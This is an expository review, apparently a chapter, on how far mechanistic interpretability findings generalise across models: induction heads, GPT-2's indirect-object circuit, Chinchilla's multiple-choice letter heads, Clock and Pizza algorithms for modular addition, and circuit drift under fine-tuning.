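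The exact wiring carried over least. Elhage and colleagues report that large transformers also build induction heads from previous-token heads, so the wiring extends beyond the toy model. But GPT-2 seems to have a second design, and the architecture with mixed keys needs no previous-token head. Gather and aggregate heads share a looser pattern with induction heads, in which one head prepares information at a position and a later head retrieves it. But they perform a different task, and Bick and colleagues developed the idea mainly from earlier research on multiple-choice questions and retrieval heads, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the induction circuit itself carried over.

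The prefix-matching score was easier to reuse because it requires only a model's attention patterns. Tom Lieberum used Olsson and colleagues' behavioural test to find likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, and Yin and Steinhardt applied a similar score to 12 models. The score let researchers compare claims about different transformers, although it couldn't show how important a head was or how it was built.

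The algorithm "find the earlier match and copy what followed" generalized the most. It applies to any system that reads a sequence, and it predicts a specific output for every test case. This makes it more useful than the function-level claim "the model learns from context", which could mean either falling loss or few-shot learning.

### Could researchers have guessed the algorithm?

One objection is that nobody needed to examine the weights to think of such a simple rule. Associative recall is older than induction heads, and Alex Graves and colleagues used it in 2014 to test the Neural Turing Machine, a network with a separate memory. A theorist who started from the rule could also have shown on paper that a single ordinary attention layer cannot follow it, using an argument like the one about the fox and the hen.

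The objection is largely right about the test for new architectures, which requires knowing the rule but not the circuit. It is less convincing about trained transformers, because a guess would not have shown which rule they had learned. The models could have relied on the cruder copying found in one-layer models, or on many unrelated shortcuts. The weights of the two-layer model showed that a previous-token head supplied the keys, which suggested the experiment with mixed keys. Bick and colleagues also had to find the relevant heads before they could replace one.

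The two kinds of detail also predict different failures. The rule alone is enough to predict that a model will wrongly continue "Mrs" with "Dursley". Predicting the mistaken phrase "keep in bay" requires knowing how a single attention head separates choosing which earlier word to attend to from using that word to predict the next one.

Knowing the circuit did not show how far the claim applied. Olsson and colleagues had a nearly complete mechanism for very small models, but they based their case for large ones on training curves and scores that were similar across sizes. Yin and Steinhardt ran ablations directly on larger models and found that FV heads become more important for few-shot learning as models grow, which the similar curves and scores had not revealed.

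## Circuit findings that stayed narrow

Researchers have described other circuits in as much detail as induction heads, but they learned less from them about other models, and sometimes about other prompts. This section covers a circuit that chooses between names in GPT-2 small, a set of heads that answers multiple-choice questions in a much larger model, and an algorithm for clock arithmetic in tiny transformers. In the first case, the heads proved more general than the algorithm researchers had attributed to them, the reverse of what defenders of abstract claims would expect.

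### Seven kinds of head for choosing a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". On prompts like this, it gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. The paper proposes that the model follows three steps: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

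They worked backwards from the output, first finding the attention heads that affect the answer directly, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. They used *path patching*, a kind of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another. The resulting circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes.

| Class of head | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
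| Previous-token | Word after the first "John" | Records that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | Second "John" | Finds the first "John" and passes on its position |
| Induction | Second "John" | Finds the word after the first "John" and passes on a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | End of the prompt | Uses these signals to turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | End of the prompt | Attends to "Mary" and raises its score |
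| Backup name mover | End of the prompt | Takes over if the name movers are missing |
| Negative name mover | End of the prompt | Lowers the score of the names it attends to |

The induction heads would normally promote the word that followed the first "John", but in this circuit the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the repeated name. A researcher who knew only the induction heads' prefix-matching scores would not have predicted this.

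To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on similar sentences about three unrelated people. They then measured the gap between the scores (logits) of the two names, which was 3.56 for the full model. The circuit alone kept 87% of that gap. But a smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's gap, so a good result on this test doesn't show that a circuit is complete.

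A harder test removes the same heads K from the circuit C and from the whole model M, and compares the remaining gaps F:

incompleteness = | F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

If the circuit contains everything the model uses, this number should be small for any choice of K. It was small when Wang and colleagues removed heads at random or one class at a time, but when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads that gave 3.09, almost as large as the model's score. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, with no pattern they could interpret.

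### When both names occur twice

The three-step algorithm should fail on prompts that repeat both names, because its second step would discard both and leave nothing to output. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary, such as one saying that she enjoyed her day, before John hands something over. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% of ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. Knowing the mechanism led them to this weakness, although they admit that someone could have found such simple examples without it. The algorithm doesn't explain why the model still favored the right name in more than three-quarters of the prompts that repeated both names.

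Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the explanation. They wrote prompts that mention Mary two or three times and John twice, and compared the full model with the original circuit. The numbers are again the difference between the two names' scores.

| Mentions of Mary | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit found for these prompts |
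|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | (the original) |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit did better than the full model on the new prompts because of how the test was run. Ordinary prompts mention Mary once, so the original circuit has no connection from a second "Mary" to the duplicate-token heads. Replacing everything outside the circuit with averages left the second "John" as the only repeated name those heads could detect. The circuit then suppressed "John" every time, which happens to be correct. In the full model, several of the same heads attend about equally to both repeated names.

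Nainani and colleagues then searched for a new circuit for each kind of prompt. Both new circuits contained all 26 of the original heads. The circuit for two mentions of Mary added 10 connections to the original 110, and the one for three mentions added 20. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, which is a fair description of the heads and their connections. But the original algorithm does not hold for these prompts, and they have only part of a replacement. One previous-token head mostly attends to whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is the right answer, but they leave a fuller account of how it chooses between two repeated names to later research.

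### The same heads on a different task

If the 26 heads were useful only for indirect objects, a researcher would need a new circuit for every task and would end up with something as complicated as the model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested this on GPT-2 medium in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They first reproduced the name circuit and found all the same classes of head, with a few changes. For instance, GPT-2 medium's negative head attended only to the repeated name, whereas those in GPT-2 small attend to all the names.

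Their second task describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. The most important 2% of heads for each task came to 32 heads, and 25 of them (78%) were the same in both. In both tasks the model detects a repeated word and uses it to decide which earlier word to copy. The main difference is in the middle of the circuit. For names, the S-inhibition heads direct the movers away from the wrong word, while for colours a few *content gatherer* heads direct them towards the right one. The overlap depends on the cut-off, and Merullo and colleagues say they have no exact way to measure it. Not all circuits overlap, since a published circuit for greater-than comparisons shares essentially nothing with the name circuit.

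GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours but chose correctly only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues noticed that the inhibition heads were active on this task but spread their attention over all three colours. They forced three inhibition heads and the negative head to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new mistakes. Changing the inhibition heads alone raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit.

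This edit is a strong test of the explanation because the researchers used what they had learned from a task about names to choose which four heads to change on a task about colours. It can't be used to repair the model in practice, since it requires knowing which colours are wrong. The result also suggests that "indirect object identification" was too narrow a name for what the heads do. Merullo and colleagues describe part of the circuit as a general procedure for copying one item from a list of candidates.

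### Answer letters in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied similar methods to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. It used six subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, to study how the model gets from the right answer to its letter. Smaller models find this step hard. On the full benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 26% when it had to give the letter, barely above chance, and 32% when scored on the text of the answers. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 68% and 65%.

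The search worked well at this scale. Of 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the direct positive effect on the right letter. When the researchers copied the activations of all 45 components from one question into a run on another, the model gave the first question's letter with most of its usual accuracy. These components include the *correct letter* heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right option and copy it. Earlier in the model, *content gatherer* heads pass them information about which option is right. Merullo and colleagues adopted the name "content gatherer" from this study for heads in GPT-2 medium that do a similar job.

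Finding out what the correct letter heads represent was harder. Lieberum and colleagues reduced the queries and keys of these heads to three dimensions without making the heads less effective. In this space, the keys for A, B, C and D sat at the corners of a tetrahedron. The researchers guessed that the space encodes "nth item in a list", so that a query for the second item would match the second label, whatever that label was. They tested this by changing the prompts.

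| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| New punctuation between options, or no introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B, P | The three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 as labels | Chinchilla did the task poorly, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing |

The feature therefore seems to represent partly position in a list and partly the particular letters A to D. Lieberum and colleagues summarise the heads in a few lines of pseudocode, but warn that its variable names are only approximately right, and that the mismatch probably matters for a question whose options are labelled 1, 2, C and D. They had found where the model selects the letter, but could not describe the selection in words that remained true when the labels changed. They suggest that Chinchilla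 may have seen many lists labelled A to D and few labelled with arbitrary letters. In a footnote, they say that multiple-choice questions are probably rare in the training data, which would explain why only the large model learned to answer them by letter.

### Adding on a clock face

The explanation of modular addition is much more exact. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by P = 113. Such networks show *grokking*, meaning that they memorise the training examples early and only much later begin to answer new ones correctly.

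The network places each number on a circle, as on a clock, and adds angles. For each possible answer c it computes the score

score(c) = Σ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), with wₖ = 2πk/P

where each k is a different *frequency*, the number of steps round the circle that separate one number from the next. The score is highest when c is the right remainder. On an ordinary clock (P = 12), 10 + 3 gives 1. With k = 1 each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, the same direction as 30°, or one o'clock. The network never handles the angles directly. It stores their sines and cosines, and combines them with the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which here gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, the cosine of 30°.

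The next table shows why more than one frequency helps.

| Candidate answer | k = 1 | k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer beats its neighbours by only 0.13, but using both frequencies makes it beat every other candidate by at least 1.

The network in the main experiment used five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues removed them, performance fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, it improved slightly. Replacing the network's scores with a weighted version of the formula also reduced the error on new examples. Few explanations of trained networks have passed such demanding checks. Knowing the mechanism let the researchers track the circuit through training. They found that it formed gradually, well before the sudden jump in accuracy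 on new examples, which corrected the natural assumption that a network learns the solution all at once during grokking.

### The same sums with a different algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a small change of design can produce another algorithm. They trained one network with ordinary attention and one whose attention was constant, so that it weighted both numbers the same way on every input. Both learned to add modulo 59 and both placed the numbers on circles. The first used the procedure above, which they call the Clock. The second used what they call the Pizza, in which the network averages the two points and works out which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in. Its score at each frequency has an extra factor:

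score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The factor makes some sums harder than others, as a 12-hour clock with k = 1 shows.

| Sum | a − b | Clock score for the right answer | Pizza score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

On the last line the two numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The centre belongs to no slice, so every candidate scores zero. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. Trained networks reduce the problem by using several circles with different frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the mistakes came at particular values of a − b, as the formula predicts. With three circles its accuracy was 91.4%, while the Clock network with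 three circles made no mistakes.

The design matters because the Clock must multiply a value from one number by a value from the other, which attention can do. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which the network's other layers can easily compute. As Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, the solution switched sharply from one algorithm to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and some used neither algorithm. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) notes that all the earlier studies still reported separate circuits for separate frequencies, so this part of the account applied to both designs.

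A more abstract description covers more networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* treats the Clock and the Pizza as versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number by combining partial clues about it. In one of the Pizza networks, a neuron with frequency 15 that responds strongly to a number also responds to the numbers 4 higher and 4 lower, because 59/15 is about 3.9. Neurons with other frequencies respond at other intervals, and only the right answer fits them all. This is also true of Clock networks, so predicting that a network is more likely to get 10 + 4 wrong than 7 + 6 requires the narrower claim that it uses the Pizza.

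The addition algorithm also helped to explain multiplication, where earlier researchers had found what looked like a messy mixture of all frequencies. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), it looked messy because they had analysed the network in terms suited to addition. The network turns multiplication into addition by using *discrete logarithms*. For example, the successive powers of 3 modulo 7 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so the discrete logarithms of 2 and 6 are their positions in this list, 2 and 3. To multiply 2 by 6, the network can add these to get 5 and then find the fifth power, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. A researcher who searched for the original addition circuit, with the numbers in their usual order, would have missed the connection.

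### Larger models and further training

Circuits can also change with a model's size. Tigges and colleagues (2024), whose Pythia research Sun and Toneva used for comparison, found that the algorithm for identifying indirect objects changed less than the list of components, which grew longer in larger models.

Training a model further can make a list of components out of date. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on tasks such as arithmetic and judging the sentiment of a text, and mapped the circuit for the task as training went on. They measured how much each connection affects the output (I) and added up the changes:

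circuit distance = Σ | I before − I after |

If one connection's effect falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and another's rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the distance is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, even if the model's answers stay the same.

Circuits moved substantially, including those for tasks the models could already do well. The attention components moved much more than the MLP layers. This is a problem for engineers who locate a task's components and then train only those, because they might freeze components the task would otherwise have moved to. Chen and colleagues argue that the method has seemed effective mainly because people use it to edit or remove facts, which depend on the more stable MLP layers.

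Some of the measured movement may be noise. Chen and colleagues also extracted circuits from different random samples of the same task's data, and the attention parts agreed less than the MLP parts. This inconsistency could make attention circuits appear to move more even if nothing had changed. It is safer for an engineer to repeat the search after training than to rely on the old circuit.

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) make a more modest kind of claim about larger models. They looked for attention heads that matter to broad abilities such as mathematics, coding and rhyming in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They switched off random groups of heads and used a regression to identify which heads were responsible for the drops in performance. Removing as few as five heads reduced performance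 on the chosen ability by up to 60% and mostly spared unrelated abilities. Heads chosen with one set of mathematics problems also mattered for another set.

Bair and colleagues found that the chosen heads did poorly by themselves, so they don't claim to have found a circuit or say what the heads compute. They switched heads off by setting their output to zero. Wang and colleagues had found that this gives noisy results in GPT-2 small, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output. But switching off the heads had little effect on unrelated tasks, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation for Bair and colleagues' results. The search procedure is easy to apply to a new model, but each list of heads applies only to the model it came from.

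### Why induction heads reached further

The table compares the three circuits with induction heads. The entries on training data are rough because none of these studies counted how often its task occurs.

| Finding | Is the task common in training data? | Can researchers measure a signature in other models? | Was it stated as an algorithm? | What did researchers reuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Probably very common, since names and phrases recur in most texts | Yes, with a prefix-matching score on random tokens | Yes, for any sequence | The rule, the score and a test for new architectures |
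| Name circuit in GPT-2 small | The exact sentence pattern is probably rare, but choosing among earlier words is common | Partly, since the tests depend on a sentence template | Yes, but it fails when both names repeat | Most of the heads on another task, and path patching |
| Correct letter heads in Chinchilla | Probably rare, according to Lieberum and colleagues | Partly, by attention to the right label in multiple-choice prompts | Yes, but it fits the labels A to D best | The idea of content gatherer heads |
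| Clock algorithm | The networks trained on nothing else | Yes, from frequencies and from how scores depend on a − b | Yes, exactly | The circles, and addition as a route to multiplication |

A detailed finding won't necessarily generalise just because the task is common, the signature is easy to measure and someone has stated the algorithm. The Clock met the last two conditions, but a change to the attention layer was still enough to replace it. Its networks also had no other task to learn. A mechanism may be harder to replace in a language model that uses it for thousands of purposes, but none of these experiments tested that.

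Four cases are too few to separate these explanations. Induction heads have the advantage in nearly every column and are also simpler than the other circuits, so any of these differences might be the one that matters. Researchers have also searched for induction heads in many more models than they have for correct letter heads, which may explain some of the difference in how widely the two findings have been reused. A fairer test would choose several dozen circuits before anyone knew how far they extended, count how often each circuit's task occurs in a public training set, and look for every circuit in the same group of models.
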